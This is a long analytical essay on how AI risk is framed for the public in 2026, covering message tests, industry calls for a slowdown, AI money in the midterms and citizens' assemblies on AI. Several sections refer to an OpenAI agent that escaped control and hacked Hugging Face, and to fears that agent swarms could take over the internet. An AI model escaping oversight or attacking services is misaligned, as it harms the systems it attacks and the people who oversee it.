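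Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement about AI made more people want politicians to act, but it raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by about as much as an optimistic statement did. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

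A campaign can also combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups run by the message-testing firm in July and August 2026. In the first round, the firm tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm instead told the story of the OpenAI agent that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Both liberals and conservatives then took the danger seriously, and many were horrified.

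The result is plausible, but the firm did not randomly assign participants to the two rounds, and it rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. The firm also says the rival pro-AI script it tested was full of weak arguments, so nobody knows how the winning message would fare against strong opposing arguments.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety policies, such as testing for risks and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits polls showing large majorities for mandatory standards. A campaign for testing therefore probably doesn't need to warn of extinction, but a campaign to ban superintelligence does, because someone whose only worry is losing a job to a chatbot has no particular reason to want that ban.

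This evidence doesn't settle which message gets more people to act. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about jobs, extinction or nothing relevant, then checked months later who had written to a legislator. Hoes and Gilardi came fairly close. They randomly assigned people to read about extinction or present harms and also asked about petitions and policies, but their article concentrates on what people believed. For now, Trippenbach and colleagues have good evidence that the extinction message is unpopular, but only weak evidence that it fails to get people to act.

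### When choosing a message becomes manufacturing agreement

Testing which explanation people understand is not dishonest. A teacher does the same thing when dropping an example that confuses the class. When Engagious added the Hugging Face incident to its script, participants learned a true fact relevant to whether AI systems can get out of control.

Another change to the same script is harder to defend. The firm first argued that AI is making people dumber, which failed because users did not think it was happening to them. It then argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Researchers can study whether relying on AI weakens people's thinking, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that AI is not dehumanising. A campaign that keeps whichever arguments score well will tend to end up with claims that nobody can check.

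Trippenbach and colleagues go further. They note that because the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot is easy to recall, people may think such deaths are more common than they are. They then recommend, with admirable openness, using such stories to make AI a bigger political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". Cass Sunstein wanted expert agencies to correct this habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. The deaths are real and campaigners are entitled to talk about them, but they could also give the number of known cases. If they omit it because the story works better without it, they are relying on people to overestimate how common such deaths are.

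One possible test is whether a message would still work if the audience knew why the campaign had chosen it. The Hugging Face story would still work if people knew it was chosen because most of them had not heard of it, but the story about the death would not if they knew it was chosen because they would overestimate how often such deaths happen. The test is imperfect because warnings can also make people suspicious of honest messages. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds made participants harder to persuade, and such a warning does not depend on whether the chatbot's arguments are good.

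Software that writes a different message for each person will make disclosure more important. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment on science funding in which participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about their own medical care. In the story, they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The participants knew they were helping to make the story up, but someone who saw a similar story about AI in an advertisement might not realize it was invented.

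Before their experiment, Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each of their petitions in each country so that participants would not worry about being identified. The study had ethical approval and the deception was small, but the petitions were on a public website, and the researchers themselves cite evidence that earlier signatures affect how well a petition does.

The hardest case is a campaign in which every statement is true but the purpose is hidden. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which could later help against catastrophic risks as well, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. If the campaign wins audits, parents who supported them to protect their children have lost nothing, since audits can do that too, and coalitions of people with different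 motives are normal in politics. But the campaign would misrepresent those parents if it then counted them as supporters of a halt to frontier AI, because they were never asked about a halt and many might have said no.

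## How political campaigns compete over AI danger

Voters hear about AI danger from presidents, senators and chief executives they already have opinions about, whereas participants in message experiments usually read about it from an invented politician or an unnamed source. On an unfamiliar issue, many people form an opinion using elite cues, which are signals from a party, leader or expert. In 2026 rival campaigns spent tens of millions of dollars trying to supply such cues on AI.

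### How an issue acquires party lines

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how voters take cues from political leaders in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A voter who has no time to study AI can adopt the position of a trusted senator or reject that of a distrusted one. The voter has to notice the message and know which side it came from, so people who follow politics closely tend to respond first. If the leaders of both parties agree, these attentive voters move in the same direction, but if the leaders disagree, the voters split too, and the best-informed partisans often end up furthest apart.

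Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States. In 1997, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, after a decade in which the parties' leaders had taken opposing sides, the gap was more than 30 percentage points, although the scientific evidence had become stronger. Leaders were probably not the only cause, since politicians also copy their voters and some voters change parties.

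For several years, AI did not clearly divide the political parties. The first prominent public signals about AI danger came from scientists and companies, mostly through open letters. As late as September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at an AI conference in Washington, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the agent that hacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) treats these cases as exceptions to a party divide that was already forming.

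### From a pause letter to a slowdown

An open letter puts pressure on politicians mainly through who signs it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and within months Musk announced a competing company, xAI.

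Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Competitors could all sign it because it did not commit them to any action.

Dario Amodei did not support the 2023 pause and still thinks it made little sense. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, but the 2023 letter also asked for time to build up regulation. Three years later, that regulation still did not exist, and Amodei was asking Congress for it. In *The Adolescence of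 Technology*, Amodei (2026) also argued that some of the "least sensible voices" warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

The next important letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They knew more than most outsiders about what the companies were building, and they had some reason to fear annoying their employers. Their employers were also moving closer together on regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had each published a plan with independent testing and an American-led body, although they disagreed about the US government's role.

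On September 12, Amodei borrowed the employees' phrase and called for a slowdown, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps: having evaluators work inside each company, coordinating between companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

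Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed by early afternoon, and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening but said the details needed work.

Amodei followed this on November 30 with five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what leaders at other companies said around the same time. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and would require laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing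 each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was no way forward without regulation.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. The companies' leaders agreed that somebody should set limits, but each had a different idea of what to limit. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had not passed a new law.

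### Whether opinion moved

By this point, an attentive voter could tell the two parties' positions on AI apart. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats in Congress arranged briefings, and Barack Obama urged people who might run for president to develop a clear plan for AI.

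National opinion barely changed. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast varied by no more than two points between February and late September, and the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise between March and September.

Overall opinion can look stable while two groups move apart. The "too fast" share was 5 points higher among Democrats and 12 points lower among Republicans in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's May poll. If the parties were the same size, those changes would average to a 3.5-point fall, which independents' answers and chance variation could easily mask. Zaller's account predicts this kind of split when leaders disagree, but differences between the two pollsters' methods may explain some or all of it.

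One likely reason the AI makers' warnings of disaster didn't raise public concern is that few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and distrusted sources persuade few people. Politicians noticed this distrust too. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington had begun to see AI leaders as a monumental political liability. Another possibility is that nearly everyone open to the warning had already accepted it. The polls may also have been too early to show a change, since they came within a few weeks of the essay and before the November proposals.

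### China and the price of waiting

David Sacks, a former Trump official who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, spent September 12 arguing that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. The strongest form of this argument is that if careful developers held back, someone less careful would build dangerous AI first, and the United States would then have little influence over how they used it. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to be having similar doubts.

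Amodei accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Amodei therefore proposes using some of the lead to slow down, while keeping export controls on chips and seeking an agreement with Beijing. The proposal is consistent, but it depends on knowing how large the lead is, and overestimating it could mean losing it.

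People who fear loss of control instead reply that it hardly matters who builds a system that nobody can control. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, winning the race would bring no security, but if people can control such systems, losing it could be very damaging. The two camps therefore disagree about the technology at least as much as about China. The public seems less worried about the race than Washington is. Fortune reported that slightly less than half of Americans thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while about eight in ten said human control should be.

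The argument that restricting AI means losing its benefits is less prominent in campaigns, though it may be harder to answer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year later would mean about 6 million more deaths.

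Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on which disaster it is meant to prevent. To save 6 million lives on average, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, since 6 million is about 0.07% of the world's population. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would support the delay if they thought the extra year could remove about a fourteenth of that risk. But a disaster that would kill a million people would not justify the delay, even if the delay were certain to prevent it. This calculation leaves out illness, future generations and everything else people value, and Amodei's proposed wait between models is much shorter than a year. Still, it helps explain why the argument about lost benefits doesn't persuade people who worry mainly about extinction, though it may persuade people who worry about smaller disasters.

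### Regulatory capture and publicity

Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which strictly means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates. Sacks meant that large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. If an outside audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Sacks added that big laboratories can spread such costs over a single family of models, while businesses increasingly use many small, specialised ones.

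Lawmakers can answer most of this by exempting small companies, as Anthropic's own proposal does. VandeHei and Allen mention another reply from safety advocates, that small models are dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. The two replies conflict, because exempting small models would protect start-ups but leave that danger unregulated, while covering them would bring back the costs Sacks objects to.

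An exemption also does not address a second form of capture. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A speed limit that applies to everyone protects the leading company's advantage by making it harder for rivals to catch up, and Anthropic was in the lead. Amodei also acknowledged that legal obstacles meant some kinds of coordination would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to restrain themselves in ways that suit them. The limit could still be good for safety, but the risk of capture is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write it.

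In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic has partly done so by adopting a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post, that 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. The wait may be shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but the difference also shows how little an unenforced promise can achieve.

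Critics on the left are more suspicious of the warnings themselves. They argue that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it to customers and investors. Karpf observed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei called for restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, according to Parekh. This suggests that investors did not expect the slowdown to be expensive, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

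The publicity theory does not explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones, which fits the theory badly. It is more plausible that the leaders are sincere about the danger and also hope to influence the rules. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Even a self-interested warning can be correct, and the Hugging Face attack happened regardless of Amodei's motives.

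### The money in the midterms

The same disagreement divided the AI industry's election spending. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million in AI money across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

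The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, even though Brockman signed the November call for limits on superintelligence. A person can consistently want a few strict national rules and no state ones, but voters would have had trouble working this out from the advertising.

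Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not use the money for elections.

Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had campaigned on AI safety.

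After that the networks became more careful. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the rest of Leading the Future's autumn money went to safe seats, where a donor can win a politician's gratitude without affecting the result. White (2026) described this in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* as a way to raise a group's apparent success rate. The table shows some of the races where the outcome was in doubt, using figures from White and Stan.

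| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
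| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |

White's figure for South Carolina is lower, at almost $4.1 million, but the outcome is the same in every count. Democrats won all four November races in the table, regardless of which AI network paid for the advertising. Public First's preferred side won in Colorado, where it opposed the Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it supported one. Democrats also won control of Congress, so the results are very weak evidence of whether voters preferred one AI policy to another. They do suggest that the money could not overcome the national mood. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

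### Data Center Darline

Voters who turned against candidates backed by AI money were often more concerned about data centres than superintelligence. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com. A group supporting Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were funding Graham's campaign in order to avoid regulation. It ended with the line "she'll put their needs ahead of yours" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

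In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate, Roger Marshall, also lost. The two advertisements took opposite sides on regulation, but both told viewers that somebody powerful was using AI at their expense.

Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. That effect is hard to separate from everything else in the election. Andrews's own list of what voters wanted included lower costs, an end to the war and better health care as well as resistance to data centres. The local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on data centres directly, and they rejected them in 40 of 41 cases. The places that held these votes probably had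 more organised opposition than most, but that alone can hardly explain such a lopsided result.

Data centres are also an exception to the theory of elite cues. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1, for sceptics of AI, to 5, for its boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, yet a majority of Republican voters oppose a new data centre in their area. People can form an opinion about a building near their home or a rise in their electricity bill without guidance from politicians, and some politicians followed the voters. Jon Husted of Ohio had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require. He still lost, in a race where the cryptocurrency industry spent far more than the AI groups.

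Concern about jobs drew in another group. AP-NORC found that about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers from AI as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Some people have both concerns. In an Associated Press story republished by Fortune, a Minnesota truck driver described being afraid of losing work to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*.

The evidence that child safety changed votes is weaker. When researchers tested which messages would make people act, those about children did nearly as well as those about jobs. Members of both parties say they want to protect children online, but a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled in Congress.

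### What the coalition could agree to restrict

These groups can vote for the same candidate without wanting the same thing. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity prices may be satisfied if the company builds it in another state, but that would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A truck driver needs limits on self-driving vehicles, which are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Parents might want age checks on chatbots. A law that made Anthropic wait 90 days between models would not help any of them much. Even if its supporters won everything they asked for, data centres, automation and companion chatbots could continue to spread.

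The groups do all distrust the companies. People who distrust a company for different reasons can all want an outsider to inspect its products, which may be why mandatory testing does so well in polls of both parties. They agree less about which systems should fail the test. Sanders wants to forbid superintelligence, Amodei wants to build very powerful AI more slowly, and many of the people who voted against data centres have never had to choose between those positions.

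Distrust also makes Anthropic an awkward ally. It helps pay for the campaign for stricter rules, but it needs data centres, sells software that may replace workers and is one of the companies the coalition's other members want to restrain. If the new Congress takes up AI, a bill for independent testing could keep most of the coalition together. A list of forbidden systems would probably divide it, first over whether to include Anthropic's next model.

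## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI

Most voters have never had to choose between banning superintelligence, slowing its development and testing it first, and pollsters give them only seconds to decide. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, observed that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls can show only roughly which proposals people would accept. Some universities and governments have therefore turned to mini-publics, small groups chosen by lot to reflect the population, which hear evidence, discuss it and give a judgment.

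The two main formats are the citizens' assembly and the deliberative poll. An assembly usually has 40 to 150 members, who write recommendations together. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. It often has several hundred participants, who answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion and do not have to agree.

### From the question to the reply

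The organisers first write the question. Some ask a panel to judge a list of proposals, while others name only a broad subject and let the members pick the topics, though picking them can take up half the panel's time.

The organisers then invite a large random sample of people. Most decline, so the organisers draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas or weights to make it resemble the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics. For example, if people over 60 made up 30% of the population but only 20% of the volunteers, each volunteer over 60 would get 1.5 times the average chance of selection.

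Members receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Ideally, people on both sides have checked these materials. Members then discuss the proposals in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure quiet members get to speak. Each group agrees on questions to ask experts with opposing views.

Members of an assembly draft recommendations and finish by voting on them. Drafting encourages compromise and can produce ideas the organisers had not thought of. A deliberative poll ends with a second questionnaire, which people fill in privately, so they are under less pressure to go along with the group. Comparing the two questionnaires shows how far opinions moved, but only on questions the organisers chose.

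The last step is a public reply from whoever has the power to act. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes such panels, covers designing and running an assembly and acting on its results. Even a well-run assembly can fail at this last step. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some, and his government weakened others.

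### What a control group adds

Opinions can change during a panel for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose that support for mandatory testing among a panel's members rises from 60% to 75% over two months, during which an AI agent hacks a company. In that time, support rises from 60% to 70% in a control group, which answers the same questionnaires but does not deliberate. The panel then accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, but without the control group the organisers would probably attribute all 15 to it.

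Comparing members with a control group works only if the two groups are similar at the start. People willing to spend a weekend discussing AI may follow the news more closely than others, and their views might have changed anyway. Even with a good control group, researchers cannot tell whether the briefing, the experts or the conversation changed people's minds.

In 2021 Fishkin's team ran an unusually large deliberative poll on climate and energy, with 962 Americans and a control group of 661. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. Most Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. But most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. In an earlier national poll, 526 Americans met in person in 2019, and Democrats and Republicans also moved closer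 together on highly partisan issues.

Researchers expect this effect mainly on complex policy questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, distinguishes such questions from symbolic issues tied to identity. AI safety still looks more like a complex policy question. The parties already hold similar views on testing and human control, so a panel could do little to bring them closer on those. It might help more on the pace of development, where they seem further apart.

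### Stanford's poll on Colorado's law

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. A separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. The participants considered proposals from Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered algorithms that help decide, for instance, who gets a job, a home or medical care. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to tell people when such an algorithm had played a part in a decision about them.

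The national sample is large enough to detect moderate effects. If half of each group supports a proposal, the difference in support between the 202 participants and 273 controls has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for the two Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion usually makes the estimates more precise, but the Colorado sample could still have revealed only large shifts among the state's residents.

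The poll also covered only part of the debate about AI. The law regulated predictive systems rather than generative ones such as chatbots, and participants discussed work, health care, housing, consumer rights and legal responsibility. A participant could finish the poll wanting much stricter rules for hiring software without having considered whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The law never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that in May 2026, a few weeks before the law was due to start, the state replaced it with a lighter one focused on disclosure. A federal agency has since suggested that national law may override even the lighter version. Stanford had organised the poll, so the legislature had not promised to follow the results or to explain why if it didn't.

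### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

Members of a Swiss assembly in November 2025 chose their own topics. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the centre, part of a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 or over. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The 40 members were drawn from this last group.

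Only about 2.5% of the people invited were available, and they differed somewhat from those who only filled in the questionnaire. For example, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% placed themselves firmly on the political right, compared with 11%. The organisers used a weighted draw to correct such differences. In the final group, 37.5% had a university-level education and 8% (three people) were firmly on the right. The draw took account of age, sex, education and politics, but apparently not of views on AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them.

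The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and sorting their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they narrowed these to five issues and wrote proposals for each. They wanted a federal AI office, long-term research funding, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They also asked for more funding for sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

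The centre counts 20 proposals, none of which would ban a type of AI system. The closest to a ban would let authors refuse to let AI use or change their work. In the preamble, the members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not say which decisions or propose a rule.

The earlier survey suggests that a lack of worry does not explain why loss of control was not among the assembly's five issues, while work was. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were as concerned about job losses. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all answers, which works out at about 40% of respondents. About 17% chose preventing unemployment.

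One likely reason is that the members had to write concrete proposals for Swiss society and politicians. This was easier for retraining or unemployment insurance than for frontier AI, whose leading developers are based in the United States and China. The 40 members may also have worried less about control than the 734 respondents did, or changed their minds after hearing the experts. Nobody asked them to vote on a ban, so the fact that they didn't propose one is only weak evidence that they would have rejected it.

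The 39 members who completed a final questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group. Some members may also have answered out of politeness to hosts they had come to like, since they rated the facilitators 10.1 out of 11 for neutrality.

### Asking about a ban

Panels on AI have seldom had to decide whether anyone should build a dangerous system. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where the county asked 40 residents how its own government should use AI. The residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They could have advised officials not to use a chatbot for some purpose, but a recommendation about frontier AI would have been outside the county's question.

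A South Korean panel on nuclear power considered a very different question. In 2017 the new president, Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, suspended work on two part-built reactors and promised to follow the advice of a citizens' panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which uses the panel's records to test AI simulations of people, reports that members were surveyed before they received any information, after they had studied the materials and after a three-day session.

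At the start, about 37% of the 471 members wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% wanted to stop. A small majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed.

| Panel | Question | Could it choose a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | Finish or abandon two reactors | Yes, it was one of the two options |
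| Stanford, 2025 | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | Not of frontier AI |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | What to do about AI in general | Yes, but nobody put one to a vote |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | How the county should use AI | Only for the county's own use |

The Cambridge review board faced a similar choice over recombinant DNA in 1976. Its members and the Koreans both let the work go ahead. The two cases show that people without technical training can give a clear answer to a question about stopping a technology, but they are far too few to show that panels tend to reject bans.

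Open and preset agendas can both skew an assembly's conclusions. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post about a planned global assembly, predicts that in most countries members would not raise AI safety unprompted. It gives the analogy of a climate assembly held in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, a conclusion politicians could then have cited for decades. But organisers who put extinction on the agenda also influence the result, because people tend to assume that a topic matters if they have been invited to spend a weekend discussing it.

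A fairer approach might be to reserve a session for extreme risks and give members several options, such as a permanent ban, a ban until developers show they can control the system, mandatory testing and no new rules. Polls show that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Panel members would have time to compare all the options and could add their own.

### Small groups and persuasive hosts

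A panel of 40 is too small to measure public opinion precisely. If its members vote 26 to 14 for a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so support in an equally well-informed population could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. A vote of 36 to 4 would be much more convincing. A group that makes up 5% of the population has about a 13% chance of having no member on a purely random panel of 40. These figures hold only if everyone invited agrees to come. The uncertainty is greater for the Swiss assembly, because 97.5% of the people invited did not agree to come.

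A larger panel would reduce chance errors but would not protect its members from a biased briefing. In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped to pay for it, gave the opening expert presentation and spoke again the next day. The members later recommended secure funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. This does not prove that the hosts steered them. Before the assembly, 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies. Even so, a panel on whether to restrict AI should not depend mainly on speakers from an institution that develops it. Its organisers could let critics and supporters each choose half the witnesses.

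Members also influence one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of Stanford's deliberative polls, found that the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, but not when their arguments were more novel. This suggests that groups do not simply follow the loudest person, but it is a correlation, and articulate people can give good reasons for a mistaken view. Organisers could test whether a panel's conclusion depends on its experts and facilitators by giving the same question to several panels with different ones.

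### Why anyone else should accept the result

Most panels can only advise, so governments can ignore them. Giving panels the power to decide would solve that problem, but it would strengthen the objection that a small group shouldn't accept risks on everyone else's behalf. For example, a panel of 200 people might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who did not sit on a panel have no duty to accept its verdict. The members resemble the public on the first day, but if the briefing and discussion work, they change their minds and may no longer think as the public does by the last day. The more they learn, the less reason outsiders have to assume that the members still share their views. A government that adopts the panel's verdict is therefore asking citizens to defer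 blindly to strangers whom they did not elect and cannot vote out.

Fishkin replies that the panel represents what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Most people will never study AI policy in depth, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on the outcome. Elections and ordinary polls therefore record many views that people have barely examined, and a low-turnout election may be less representative than a good random sample. Fishkin would publish the briefing materials so that outsiders can judge the reasons, and would like far more people to deliberate this way.

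This is a good argument for taking a panel's advice seriously, but it does not show that the public has consented. A patient who would agree to an operation after reading all the medical notes has not agreed to it yet. The difference matters most when a mistake cannot be undone, as would be the case if a dangerous system escaped human control. Lafont would still use panels to challenge official policy and start a wider debate.

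One way to satisfy both is to let a panel write a proposal and the public vote on it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, almost every member of an assembly supported a new voting system in 2004, but it failed in the referendum because 58% voted for it and the government required 60%.

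Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, is more optimistic. She studied three projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado and concluded that Americans are willing to accept the outcomes of such bodies, although she also found representativeness and accountability hard to achieve. Her finding may not apply to decisions about a risk of extinction, which are harder to accept than decisions about local services or housing.

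### Values, facts and emergencies

A panel's lack of technical knowledge matters more for some tasks than others. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) recommends assemblies for judging how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose. Working out why an AI system malfunctioned is a job for specialists, who can act quickly and handle information that might help an attacker.

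A citizens' assembly meets too slowly to decide whether to shut down an AI system that has escaped, but it could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, engineers would reconstruct what the agents did, and citizens would judge whether the company and the government had acted acceptably.

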